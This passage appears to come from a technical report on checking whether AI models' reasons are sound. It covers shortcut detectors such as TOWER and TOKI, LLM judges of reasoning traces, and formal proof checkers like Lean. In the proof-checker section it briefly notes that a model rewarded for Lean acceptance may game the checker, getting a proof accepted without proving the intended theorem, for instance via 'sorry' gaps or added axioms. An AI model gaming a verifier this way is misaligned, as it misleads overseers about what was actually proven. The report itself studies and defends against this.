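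Some gaps in the human annotations come from the instructions. In a collection of long film reviews, the annotators were not asked to find all the evidence, and they marked about 11% of the words. Wikipedia comments that contain no personal attack give annotators nothing to mark, so precision is 0 whatever the model relies on.

Marked evidence can still be informative. Carton and colleagues found that using only the marked passages improved a model's accuracy on the long film reviews, though not on the Wikipedia comments. But they conclude that human-marked evidence "may not be simply treated as gold standard". Low overlap is therefore a reason to look at a prediction, but somebody should check the marks before attributing the low overlap to the model.

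High overlap becomes less informative if developers have trained the model to produce it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut, which was either a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. They then tried several ways of training the model to rely on the garment.

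Two of the methods directly adjusted the model's heat maps to match the garment's outline, which increased the share of the heat map that fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average. But average accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points on test images where the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Training the model on pictures that showed only the garment raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but had a smaller effect on the heat maps. So developers can make the explanations look much better while the model still uses the shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

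### TOWER and word embeddings

Marking evidence in every text is a lot of work, and TOWER, the program by Cho and colleagues, doesn't require it. TOWER relies on the assumption that a good reason for choosing a class will be a word related in meaning to the class's name, and it measures how closely the two are related with *word embeddings*.

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns these numbers from a large amount of text, giving similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and the similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In one well-known set of embeddings, "Post" has a similarity of only 0.054 to "Christianity" and 0.065 to "Atheism".

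TOWER judges a correct prediction in four steps:

1. Get the most influential words from LIME.
2. Measure each word's similarity to the class name in five different sets of embeddings.
3. For each set, call the word related, unrelated or, if its similarity is close to the threshold, undefined.
4. Combine these results into a verdict of trustworthy, untrustworthy or undefined.

A similarity of 0.3 may be high in one set of embeddings and low in another, so each set needs its own threshold. To find it, the researchers took 32,000 pairs of synonyms and 32,000 random pairs, and looked for the value that best separated the two groups. Using synonyms makes sense for "film" and "movie", but many related words are not synonyms, such as "penguin" and "Antarctica", an example from Tung and colleagues.

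Cho and colleagues first tested TOWER on classifiers they had deliberately spoiled. They picked a random sentence from Wikipedia for each class and appended it to some of that class's training texts, so that a classifier could learn to recognize the sentence instead of the subject. In all 20 combinations of five text collections and four kinds of classifier, TOWER's average trustworthiness score fell as the share of altered training texts rose. Altering all the texts instead of none lowered the score by 0.07 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Deleting words from the training texts usually had little effect on the score, which is reassuring because deletion doesn't create a shortcut.

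This was an easy test, though, because the added sentences had nothing to do with the classes, and the researchers had chosen the TOWER settings that gave the steepest fall out of 96 options.

TOWER did much worse on the 328 explanations that people had labelled. The table leaves out 14 cases that the human judges called undefined. Its counts are approximate because they are inferred from the published figures.

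| Human label | TOWER accepted | TOWER rejected | TOWER undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy (293) | about 117 | 60 | about 116 |
| Untrustworthy (21) | 3 | 10 | 8 |

TOWER found 10 of the 21 untrustworthy cases, a recall of 0.48. Its precision was 0.14, so about six out of seven rejections were wrong. Since 6% of all the labelled cases were untrustworthy, a rejection by TOWER roughly doubled the chance that a case was untrustworthy, which is not enough to act on.

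TOWER's own verdicts influenced which cases the researchers selected, so the recall may not hold for other texts. The selection should affect the precision much less.

Vague class names seem to cause many of the errors. TOWER's verdict was the opposite of the human judges' in 63 cases, and 32 of these involved reviews classed as "positive" or "negative". "Gripping" is a good reason to call a film review positive, but people don't use it in the same contexts as the word "positive".

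### How TOKI works

TOKI, by Tung and colleagues, tries to solve this problem by building a list of keywords for each class before it judges anything. It gets the keywords from the classifier's own explanations, on the assumption that the classifier has learned some good reasons along with any bad ones. For a class c, it takes four steps:

1. Explain every training text that the classifier correctly assigned to c.
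2. Put all the influential words from these explanations into a pool, W, and average each word's importance scores.
3. Group the words in the pool into clusters with similar embeddings.
4. Keep each cluster whose average embedding is similar enough to the class name. The words in these clusters are the keywords, K, and the remaining words form a second list, F.

To judge a new prediction, TOKI looks up each influential word's closest match in the pool. If the match is a keyword, the word counts as related (r = 1), and otherwise as unrelated (r = 0). With s for a word's importance score, TOKI then calculates

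related weight = Σ s × r

unrelated weight = Σ s × (1 − r)

and accepts the prediction if the related weight is at least as large as the unrelated weight.

In this invented example, a news classifier has a class called "sport". The embeddings are arrows on a flat page, although real ones have many more dimensions, and the threshold for similarity to the class name is 0.4.

| Word in the pool | Angle from "sport" | Similarity to "sport" |
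|---|---|---|
| team | 50° | 0.64 |
| match | 60° | 0.50 |
| referee | 70° | 0.34 |
| Thursday | −90° | 0.00 |
| Friday | −100° | −0.17 |

A direct comparison with the class name, "sport", would exclude "referee", because its similarity of 0.34 is below the threshold. But the vectors for "team", "match" and "referee" point in similar directions, so TOKI puts the three words in one cluster. The cluster's average vector is 60° away from "sport", a similarity of 0.50, which is high enough for all three words to become keywords. The two weekdays form another cluster, whose similarity is too low for them to become keywords.

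Suppose the classifier correctly labels an article "sport" because of "referee" (0.30), "Thursday" (0.25), "umpire" (0.15) and "said" (0.10). "Umpire" is not in the pool, but its closest match is "referee", so it counts as related. The closest match to "said" is "Thursday", so it counts as unrelated. The related weight is 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45 and the unrelated weight is 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35, so TOKI accepts the prediction.

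TOKI accepts it even though 44% of the weight is on unrelated words. This rule is reasonable for finding predictions that rest mainly on bad reasons. However, a classifier that partly depends on the day of the week could pass every time, so an evaluator would learn more from the percentage than from the verdict.

### TOKI's results and the base rates

Tung and colleagues tested TOKI on the same five datasets they used to test confidence. The human labels measure different things across these datasets. For the newsgroup posts and film reviews, crowdworkers saw the highlighted words and guessed the classifier's output, and a confident correct guess counted in the prediction's favour. For mental health and hate speech, the labels came from the overlap between the highlighted words and marked evidence. For software issues, annotators had rated whether the words were unambiguous and related to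 the prediction.

The table compares TOKI, using LIME, with a judge who accepts everything. The counts in the last column come from the published rates.

| Texts | Accuracy of accepting everything | TOKI's accuracy | TOKI's specificity | Rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts and film reviews | 86.9% | 93.0% | 63.8% | 30 of 38 |
| Posts about mental health | 62.0% | 87.8% | 77.5% | 573 of 644 |
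| Hate speech | 90.8% | 93.3% | 66.1% | 201 of 318 |
| Software issue reports | 98.0% | 95.8% | 68.9% | 31 of 112 |
| Six further collections | 92.2% | 92.2% | 73.7% | 14 of 28 |

The last row is the dataset that the researchers themselves labelled, with 226 good cases and 19 bad ones. TOKI has the same accuracy there as a judge who accepts every case, but its specificity is higher, since it rejected 14 of the 19 bad cases and that judge would reject none. It also rejected 14 good cases, so half of its rejections were right.

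That would still be very useful for deciding which cases people should check. Someone who read the 28 rejected cases would find 14 bad ones, while 28 cases picked at random would contain about two. But there were only 19 bad cases, so the 95% confidence interval for the specificity is wide, from roughly 51% to 88%.

The share of TOKI's rejections that were right depends mostly on how common bad reasons are, as with people's reports of errors. It was 89% for mental health, where 38% of the predictions had bad reasons, but 28% for software issues, where 2% did. TOKI's specificity was fairly similar in both cases.

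Tung and colleagues state in their abstract that TOKI is 142% more accurate than a baseline that relies on the classifier's confidence. Their detailed results show much smaller gains, from about 1.5% on software issues to 46% on hate speech. A 142% gain is possible only if the baseline's accuracy is below 42%, and the lowest accuracy in these results is 61.5%. The baseline is also weak, since accepting everything was more accurate than using confidence on all five datasets.

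A better comparison is with a version of TOKI that skips the keywords and, much like TOWER, compares words directly with the class name. On hate speech, this version accepted 1.4% of the good predictions, while the full version accepted 96.1%. On the newsgroup posts and film reviews, the figures were 20.9% and 97.4%. This is strong evidence that the keywords help.

The results are probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose how tightly to cluster the words by checking which setting worked best on the same benchmark. When the clusters were too loose, TOKI treated every word as a keyword and accepted nearly everything.

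TOKI is also slow when it uses LIME. Building the keywords took four days, and judging 3,306 hate speech predictions then took more than five days, or about 140 seconds each. Replacing LIME with word omission cut the judging time to about 1.5 seconds per prediction, but specificity fell from 66% to 54%.

### What relatedness to a class name leaves out

*LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a 2026 review of automated software testing, recommends asking what gives a program's verdict its authority, meaning whatever one would point to when defending the verdict. For TOWER and TOKI, it is the way people use words in the texts used to train the embeddings. That usage is good evidence that "referee" has something to do with sport, but it can't show whether a classifier is right to rely on the word.

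One gap is that Tung and colleagues count antonyms such as "hot" and "cold" as related. They also note that common embeddings treat "expensive" as similar to "cheaper". If a classifier labeled a review positive because of the word "awful", that word might well count as related to "positive". This is a serious weakness for judging sentiment, where the task is to tell opposites apart.

Shortcuts can also be related in meaning to the class. A hate speech classifier that flags every post naming a religious group would be relying on words that often appear in discussions of hate speech, so TOKI could easily rate its reasons as acceptable. The same would happen with images if a program compared the names of objects with the class. Boggust and colleagues mention a model that predicted "arctic fox" because of snow, and "snow" is closely related to "arctic". Measuring relatedness works best for catching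 shortcuts like "Posting", which people also recognise easily.

In other cases, a good reason has no obvious relation to the class name. The best evidence that a comment contains no personal attack is the absence of insults, which can't be shown by highlighting words. If the classes are called "type A" and "type B", the names provide nothing to compare the highlighted words with. Cho and colleagues suggest replacing the class name with a longer description or definition. This would help with vague names, but not with opposites or with shortcuts that fit the subject.

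### A successor for computer code

*UntrustVul* (Tung, Du and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to models that look for security flaws in software. Here the record is a list of lines of code with importance scores. The program compares these lines with lines that were vulnerable in the past, which is a more relevant standard than similarity to a class name. It also traces how the code runs, because a harmless-looking line can matter if it controls a dangerous one.

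In one example, a function opened a file without checking whether its name pointed somewhere else. The model LineVul correctly flagged the function as vulnerable with nearly 100% confidence, but the vulnerable line had an importance score of only 8%. Two lines on a different branch of the code scored 27% and 18%. A developer who followed these highlights would have tried to fix the wrong lines.

UntrustVul gives each line that resembles a past vulnerability a score equal to its importance. A line that only leads to such a line gets

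(its own importance + the importance of the line it reaches) ÷ (1 + number of steps between them).

Another model, SVulD, assigned an importance of 0.32 to the vulnerable line in the same function and 0.13 to the condition that controls it. The vulnerable line's score is also 0.32, and the condition, one step away, scores (0.13 + 0.32) ÷ 2 = 0.225. Lines that don't lead to anything suspicious score 0. A low total suggests that the model relied on the wrong lines.

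The researchers tested UntrustVul on about 115,000 predictions and report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 82% to 94% for finding untrustworthy ones. But they had labelled 64% to 93% of the predictions untrustworthy, depending on the model and dataset, so a program that flagged every prediction would have an F1 of 78% to 96%. AUC is better evidence. It is the chance that UntrustVul ranks a random untrustworthy prediction as more suspicious than a random trustworthy one. It was 70% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

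The labels were very strict. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if the IoU between the highlighted lines and the vulnerable lines was 0.5 or less. If a function has one vulnerable line and the model highlights that line and one other, the IoU is exactly 0.5 and the prediction is labeled untrustworthy. Many of these predictions may have highlighted the right lines along with some surrounding code.

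### Successors for images

A program can compare a patch of pixels with a class name only after something identifies what the patch shows. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes a method that divides pictures into meaningful regions and summarises how much each kind of region contributes across many pictures. In tests, the method revealed shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the images. A person still has to decide whether a region is a proper reason for the classification.

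Other methods look for shortcuts by comparing models or inputs. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers, 2025) ranks image regions by their importance to three models: the one under test, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute of the people in the images. If the tested model's ranking is similar to the attribute model's, the tested model may be using the attribute as a shortcut. This method can work even when people would not notice anything odd in the image, but the evaluator has to choose the attribute in advance.

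*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) measures how much the picture and the text each contributed to a prediction by a classifier that uses both, and flags cases where the balance is unusual for that model. In a test with planted shortcuts, the method flagged all of those in the pictures and 73.8% of those in the texts, with no false alarms on inputs without a shortcut. However, it depends on the shortcut being rare. If a large share of the ordinary inputs contained the same shortcut, as with the newsgroup header, relying on it would look normal.

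Evaluators can check a single suspicious region by measuring how much of the evidence lies there and then editing the region. *Seeing Why* (2026) describes a classifier whose heat maps for leopards were concentrated along the top edge. The leopard photographs had a dark top row of pixels that the other classes lacked. A border two pixels wide covered 23% of each picture but contained a median of 89% of the evidence for "leopard". Blanking out the border reduced accuracy on leopards to 10% and accuracy over all classes from 62% to 47%. Trimming 4% from every side removed the dark row.

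## Checking written reasoning step by step

A reasoning trace contains an argument, so a checker can test whether each step is right (its validity), which is impossible with a list of highlighted words. Testing whether a step influenced the answer requires a different method, such as resampling.

### What to ask of each step

Someone first has to divide the trace into steps. It is easiest to split it at line breaks or the ends of sentences, but one sentence may contain three inferences and the next may contain none, such as "Let me check that again". Ideally, each step makes one claim that a checker can judge right or wrong.

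Suppose a model has to work out when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. It answers 16:15, which is correct, with this invented trace:

| Step | Is it true? | Does it follow from what came before? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The journey of 95 minutes takes 1 hour 25 minutes. | No, it takes 1 hour 35 minutes | No |
| 2. One hour after 14:40 is 15:40. | Yes | Yes |
| 3. After another 25 minutes, the train arrives at 16:15. | Its arrival time is right | No, 25 minutes after 15:40 is 16:05 |

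The model made two ten-minute mistakes in opposite directions, so they cancelled out. Checking only the answer would miss both. So would treating the whole calculation as one step, because 95 minutes after 14:40 is 16:15. But if the model makes only one of these mistakes on the next question, its answer will be wrong by ten minutes.

The example also shows why a checker needs to ask both whether a step is true and whether it follows from the earlier steps. The arrival time in step 3 is true but doesn't follow, because the model made an addition error. Correct addition would have given 16:05, which is the wrong arrival time.

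A checker should also verify that the trace uses all the relevant facts. If the question had asked for the local time and stated that the destination was one hour ahead, a trace could ignore the time difference, calculate 16:15 with no false steps, and give the wrong answer.

Missing steps are hard to find because they leave no faulty sentence in the text. In Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar's *Medical reasoning in LLMs* (2025), the language model DeepSeek R1 considered a patient whose leg had suddenly lost its blood supply. It recognised the likely cause and the urgency, and chose surgery to remove the clot, but it skipped the immediate next step, a drip of the blood thinner heparin. The researchers analysed only the seven questions out of 100 that the model got wrong, so their study can't show whether the model had good reasons for its 93 correct answers.

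Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical checks wherever possible, such as redoing the arithmetic, running any code in the trace, or repeating a tool call to see whether it gives the reported result. A calculator would catch both mistakes about the train. The researchers treat a judge who applies written criteria as a fallback that provides weaker evidence.

### Models trained on labelled steps

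One kind of automatic checker is trained on steps that people have marked. The best-known early dataset is PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023. It contains about 800,000 labels for individual steps in a language model's solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. A model trained on such labels takes the question and the steps so far, then estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. PRM800K is mostly of historical interest now, since leading models solve much harder problems.

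ProcessBench is the 2024 benchmark mentioned near the start of this report, in which up to 51.8% of right answers came with invalid traces. It tests whether a checker can find the first wrong step, or recognise that there isn't one. The checker only has to find the first error, so the benchmark doesn't need a rule for marking a later step that reasons correctly from a mistake. In the train example, the right response is "step 1". That is enough to reject the trace, but a checker can get full marks without noticing the problem in step 3, which would also need fixing to correct the trace.

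ProcessBench combines a checker's accuracy on flawed traces with its accuracy on sound ones:

score = 2 × (accuracy on flawed traces × accuracy on sound traces) ÷ (sum of the two accuracies).

Scoring a checker by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on sound and flawed traces prevents it from doing well by approving nearly everything. A checker that approves 90% of the sound traces but finds the error in only 10% of the flawed ones scores 18%, whereas the ordinary average would be 50%.

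A checker that rejects a trace if it flags any step can be very accurate on single steps and still reject most of the long traces it ought to accept. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of correct steps. If its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one step in 64% of sound traces with 50 steps (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Evaluators should therefore measure a checker's error rates on whole traces of the length they expect to judge.

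### Language models as judges

Evaluators can also ask a general language model to judge the reasoning. This requires no special training and works on subjects for which nobody has labelled any steps. How well it works depends heavily on what the model is given to compare the reasoning with.

Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, collected 500 difficult medical questions and had medical experts write out the reasoning for each one, step by step. Twelve language models then answered the questions and explained their answers. The judge, usually GPT-4o-mini, received the question, a model's whole explanation and one expert step at a time. It had to decide whether the explanation supported that step. The score for an explanation is

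number of expert steps that it supports ÷ number of expert steps.

Medical professionals scored the explanations separately, by counting the steps they considered necessary and how many of those steps each explanation included. The researchers also tested the judge without the experts' reasoning, so it had to identify the necessary steps itself.

| Who scored the explanations | Lowest average for a model | Highest average for a model | Correlation with the professionals' scores |
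|---|---|---|---|
| Medical professionals | 0.453 | 0.759 | |
| Judge with the expert steps | 0.482 | 0.769 | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| Judge without the expert steps | 0.823 | 0.907 | 0.01 to 0.27 |

Without the expert steps, the judge gave every model a high score, and its scores were only weakly related to the professionals' scores. With the steps, it nearly matched the professionals. The judging took about 52 minutes and cost 80 cents, compared with almost 62 hours for the professionals, although experts first had to write the 500 sets of steps. The judge also had to be reasonably capable. Even with the expert steps, three small Llama models were much more lenient than larger judges.

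When the researchers treated the professionals' assessments as correct, the judge had a precision of 0.849 and a recall of 0.839. The professionals agreed with about 85% of what it credited, and it credited about 84% of what they credited. These figures don't measure its specificity, the share of missing steps that it marked as missing. Specificity would be about 78% if the figures count individual steps and about 60% of the necessary steps were present, which is roughly the middle of the range for the 12 models.

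The judge was sometimes too lenient and sometimes too harsh. In one case, it gave credit for an idea that the model had considered and later rejected. In another, it marked an explanation down for omitting essential information that the professionals found in it. The first error is a particular risk with reasoning traces, which often contain abandoned ideas. A judge given each step without the rest of the trace could not avoid this error.

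This method measures how much of the experts' reasoning an explanation covers, but it doesn't check every step the model wrote. An explanation could include all the experts' steps, add a dangerous falsehood and still get full marks. An explanation could also score badly despite reaching the right diagnosis through sound reasoning that the experts hadn't thought of.

MedGemma-27B had the highest reasoning score but answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly, while OpenAI's o3 answered 69.2% correctly and scored lower for reasoning. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy is a poor measure of reasoning. That may be right, but the difference in reasoning scores could partly reflect how much reasoning each model displayed. A model that writes more will tend to cover more of the expert steps, and OpenAI does not release o3's raw trace.

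### How a reasoning chain sways the judge

A judge without a reference has to work out whether the reasoning is right, and a fluent argument can mislead it. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small language model, answer 500 factual questions. Only 23.2% of its answers were correct. Qwen3-8B and other models then judged each answer twice, once with the reasoning behind it and once without.

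The rates below are recalculated from the published figures, which give errors as shares of all answers.

| Judge | Right answers accepted: answer only | Right answers accepted: with reasoning | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | Wrong answers accepted: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 96% | 50% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 83% | 30% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% | 75% | 45% | 23% |
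| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% | 56% | 29% | 8% |

Qwen3-8B accepted 88.0% of all answers when it saw the reasoning, up from 57.8% without it. The other six smaller judges also accepted more answers when they saw the reasoning.

Tu and colleagues conclude that stronger judges can use the reasoning to find errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did reject many more wrong answers, but the share of right answers it rejected also rose, from 9% to 44%. The gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shrank from 62 percentage points to 48, so it became stricter without becoming better at telling them apart. Its overall accuracy still rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, because most of the answers were wrong and it rejected more of those. Of these four judges, only DeepSeek-V3.1 widened the gap, by about five points, and that could be chance because there were only 116 right answers.

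The reverse happened on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where 94% of the answers were right. Seeing the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 75.2% to 94.6%, only slightly above the 94% it would have scored by accepting every answer. With the reasoning, Qwen3-8B accepted 99% of the answers.

Better-written reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1 made every judge, including the strong ones, more likely to accept that model's wrong answers. When the researchers inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer, and inserting false statements instead had a larger effect. Judges evidently respond to falsehoods, as they should, but also to how smoothly the text reads.

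Newer models may well be better judges, and the models in this experiment judged whether the answer was right, not whether each step was valid. Even so, an evaluator who plans to use a model as a judge should test it on traces with known errors, including some very well-written ones.

### Right answers with wrong justifications

The most important case for this report is a right answer with a bad reason. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) includes a test of this. A model writes a correct answer with a deliberately flawed justification, then judges what it wrote. The researchers measure how often its judgement agrees with the original instruction, with a correction for chance like the one in Cohen's kappa. A score of 1 means the model always recognised the flaw it had been asked to include, and 0 means it did no better than guessing. The average over ten models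 was 0.58, but scores varied widely. GPT-4o scored 1.00, Gemini 3 Pro 0.90, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.24 and GPT-5 −0.05. The standard errors are as large as 0.21 for some models, so small differences mean little, but the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is too large to be explained by noise.

When both the answer and the justification were wrong, the average rose to 0.79. Models may therefore miss bad reasoning more often when its conclusion matches their own answer, much as the crowdworkers did when they agreed with a moral verdict.

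A model with a low score may have missed the flaw, or it may have failed to write a flawed justification, in which case it was right to approve it. Nobody outside the experiment labelled the justifications, so the scores don't show which happened. GPT-5's result is a reason to test the model carefully before using it as a judge, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5 is a bad judge.

High consistency scores don't prove good judgement either. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the models' average consistency on 12 such tests with how often the models repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after accounting for their scores on medical exam questions. This pattern comes from only ten models and doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. But a model that misunderstands something can easily make the same mistake when it checks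 its own work. Evaluators should use a different model as the judge where possible, and compare its verdicts with labels from people who know the subject.

### What a proof checker guarantees

A formal proof checker, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program that reads a theorem and its proof in a formal language where every symbol has a fixed meaning. It accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps by the rules of logic, so persuasive writing has no effect on it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly report on AI and mathematics, describes the aim as removing expertise and persuasion from the process. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists Fermat's Last Theorem and the four-colour theorem among the results that people or AI systems have formalised.

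As Lee (2026) puts it in *(auto)formalization, but why*, a proof checker's acceptance shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms and assumptions used. Those assumptions need checking. In Lean, an author can use the keyword "sorry" to leave a gap in a proof and still compile the rest, or can add an axiom that assumes the very thing to be proved. Both are easy to search for.

The checker can also contain a mistake. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematics blog Xena, mentions a bug that affected Lean's soundness, meaning its ability to reject false proofs. The post adds that proofs written by AI need additional tests, because a model rewarded when Lean accepts its proofs may find a way to get one accepted without proving the intended theorem. Checking a proof with a second, independent checker reduces the risk from bugs, but it doesn't help if the proof is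 of the wrong theorem.

### Translating the problem into formal language

A proof checker doesn't check whether a formal theorem means what people think it means. In Lean, for example, subtraction between natural numbers never goes below zero, so Lean will accept a proof that 3 − 5 equals 0. The proof is correct under Lean's definition, but someone who translated a problem about debts this way could prove that a person with £3 who owes £5 ends up owing nothing. Someone who understands the original problem has to read the formal statement and its definitions to catch this.

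Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks that are easy to confuse. In the first, the AI is given a theorem that has already been translated correctly into Lean, and it has to find any proof that Lean accepts. In the second, it has to translate a whole written text so that each formal definition and step matches the original. Success at the first task proves the theorem, but it doesn't show that the written proof was right, because the AI may have repaired or replaced the argument.

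Their main example is OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Readers can rely on the Lean proof to know whether the theorem is true, but not to evaluate the written reasoning, because Lean checked a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve the ambiguities in every possible mathematical text, so no program can always translate faithfully. Experts can still agree on how to translate a particular theorem, and they often do.

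AI has quickly become better at translating written proofs into formal ones. According to Quanta Magazine, a paper from Meta in May 2026 that claimed to formalise 26 textbooks was full of errors. In September, Anthropic's models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts were satisfied with the result. The company Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers that human reviewers had presumably missed.

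Formal proofs can be far too long to read. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Anthropic's models produced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in November that runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. People only have to check the final statement, the definitions it depends on and the list of axioms, which together are much shorter than the proof.

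### Accepting a proof without liking the route

Two results from 2026 show that mathematicians can accept an argument even when the way it was found seems unnatural to them, or when they don't know how it was found.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials. If such a map can be reversed in a small region around every point, the conjecture holds that it can be reversed everywhere. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample with three variables, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable. Terence Tao sets it out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. With x, y and z as the inputs, the three outputs are:

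- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A short calculation shows that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, which guarantees that the map is reversible near each point. But the map as a whole is not reversible, because the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check this by hand. For the second input, xy is −3/2, the first output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two outputs are 0.

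Brute force would have been very unlikely to find the formula. Tao points out that about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant had to be zero, while the map's three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust (120 each). Mathematicians later found a geometric explanation. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to write it as a linear factor times a quadratic. This is why three different inputs can give the same output. Tao still had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one part of the construction.

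None of this affected whether the counterexample was right. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it independently in Isabelle, and Lean versions appeared on the day of the announcement. Someone who thought Claude Fable had found the formula by a strange method or by luck would still have to accept it.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a harder case because nobody can check it by hand. Under the usual assumptions, the conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is computationally intractable. OpenAI released an AI-written proof in October 2026, with a version in Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had tried to prove the conjecture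 for many years. She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, with irrelevant citations and a bizarre new construction at its centre. She called it "alien craziness", and still thought a more natural proof might exist.

This proof would have failed on first reading if the standard were that reasoning should resemble an expert's. It meets the standard of validity because Lean accepted it, even though apparently almost no human understood it at the time. Moshkovitz's criticisms still matter for the written paper, which is meant to explain the proof to people. But the Lean proof would still be valid even if the paper explained it poorly or contained mistakes.

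Some mathematicians want more than formal verification. Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he argues that this is basically an appeal to authority. He says he doesn't know a theorem is true until he has studied the proof himself. Lean is an unusually good authority, since anyone can run the check again, but Friedman is right that running it doesn't show anyone why the theorem is true.

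A valid proof also doesn't show how the model found it. Claude Fable may have tried thousands of bad ideas before it reached the counterexample, and none of them appear in the formula. This hardly matters for a theorem, which is true however it was discovered, but it matters much more when an evaluator wants to predict how the model will do on the next problem, which may have no proof.

### Domains without a proof checker

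No formal checker can certify a complete argument in medicine, ethics, history or film criticism. In law, a program can check whether a conclusion follows once someone has encoded the statute and the facts, but courts exist largely to decide what the facts were and what the statute means. In software, a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but people have to decide whether the specification describes what they wanted.

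The difficulty in these domains is usually verifying the premises. A checker could confirm that a diagnosis follows from ten stated medical facts, but it couldn't confirm that the patient's cough was dry, that the textbook's rule applies to a pregnant woman, or that the doctor remembered to ask about recent travel. If a premise were false, the checker would still accept a conclusion that followed from it.

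Programs can still check parts of such arguments. If a model recommends 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram for a child who weighs 20 kilograms, one program can confirm that the dose is 300 milligrams, and another can check the child's weight against the medical record. A doctor, or a model that evaluators have tested against doctors, has to judge whether the child should have the drug at all.

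## Turning the judgements into a verdict on the model

A company that has judged hundreds of a model's reasons, case by case, still has to decide whether to use the model. The share of reasons the judges accepted is the obvious summary, but it can mislead if the cases are unrepresentative, the judges make mistakes, or acceptable reasons accompany wrong answers as often as right ones.

### What the measurement needs

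To defend a verdict, the evaluators need six things:

- a stated population of inputs, with cases drawn from it at random;
- a record of the reasoning in each case, with evidence that it is faithful;
- a written standard;
- judges with known sensitivity and specificity;
- enough cases with unacceptable reasons to measure the specificity well;
- a threshold for passing, fixed before anyone sees the results.

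It is easy to average a model's scores over the wrong set of cases. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) scored ten language models on the records of 300 patients at a public hospital in South Africa. They picked 161 of these patients because the models and the ward doctors disagreed about the diagnosis. That is a sensible way to find difficult cases, but it means that an average over the 300 doesn't represent the hospital's usual mix of patients. Two of the models also diagnosed only about 65% of the patients, because they accepted no more than 100 images at a time, and the researchers scored each model only on the cases it answered. Scores changed little when the comparison was restricted to the 195 cases that every model answered, but a hospital would still want to know that a model can't diagnose about a third of the patients.

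Evidence of faithfulness may also hold for only some inputs. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, asked language models whether a picture persuasively conveys a message, such as "Make coffee at home". They then edited each picture to weaken the evidence the model had cited, and checked whether the model became less confident in its answer. One model's confidence fell 74.6% of the time on pictures that people largely agreed about, but 51.9% of the time on pictures that had divided people evenly, about the same rate as for edits unrelated to the cited evidence.

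Agha and colleagues have set in advance the agreement that language models must reach before replacing physicians as judges in their study. The models need a weighted kappa of at least 0.60 (which penalises large disagreements more than small ones) and an intraclass correlation above 0.75. Physicians will keep scoring any item on which the models fall short. An ordinary correlation doesn't count, because a judge that scored every response one point higher than the physicians did would still correlate perfectly with them.

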